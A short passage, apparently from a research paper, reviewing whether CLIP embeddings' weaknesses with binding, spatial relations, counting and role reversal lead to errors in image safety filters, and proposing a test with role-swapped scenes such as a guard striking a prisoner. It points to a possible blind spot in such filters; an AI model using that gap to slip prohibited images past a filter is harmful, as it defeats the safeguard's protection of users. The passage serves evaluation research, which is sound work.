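It is still an inference that failures in binding, spatial relations and counting lead to filter errors. Delisle and Perona used their edited scenes to test caption matching, not filters. Most of Helbling and colleagues' edits change an object or a symbol, so they provide little evidence about roles. None of these studies tests a CLIP-based filter on pictures in which two people exchange roles, such as a guard striking a prisoner and a prisoner striking a guard.

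If a policy treats the two cases differently, researchers could use such pictures for a direct test, running a concept threshold and a trained classifier on the same embeddings. If only the threshold failed, the embeddings would contain information about the roles that the threshold does not use.
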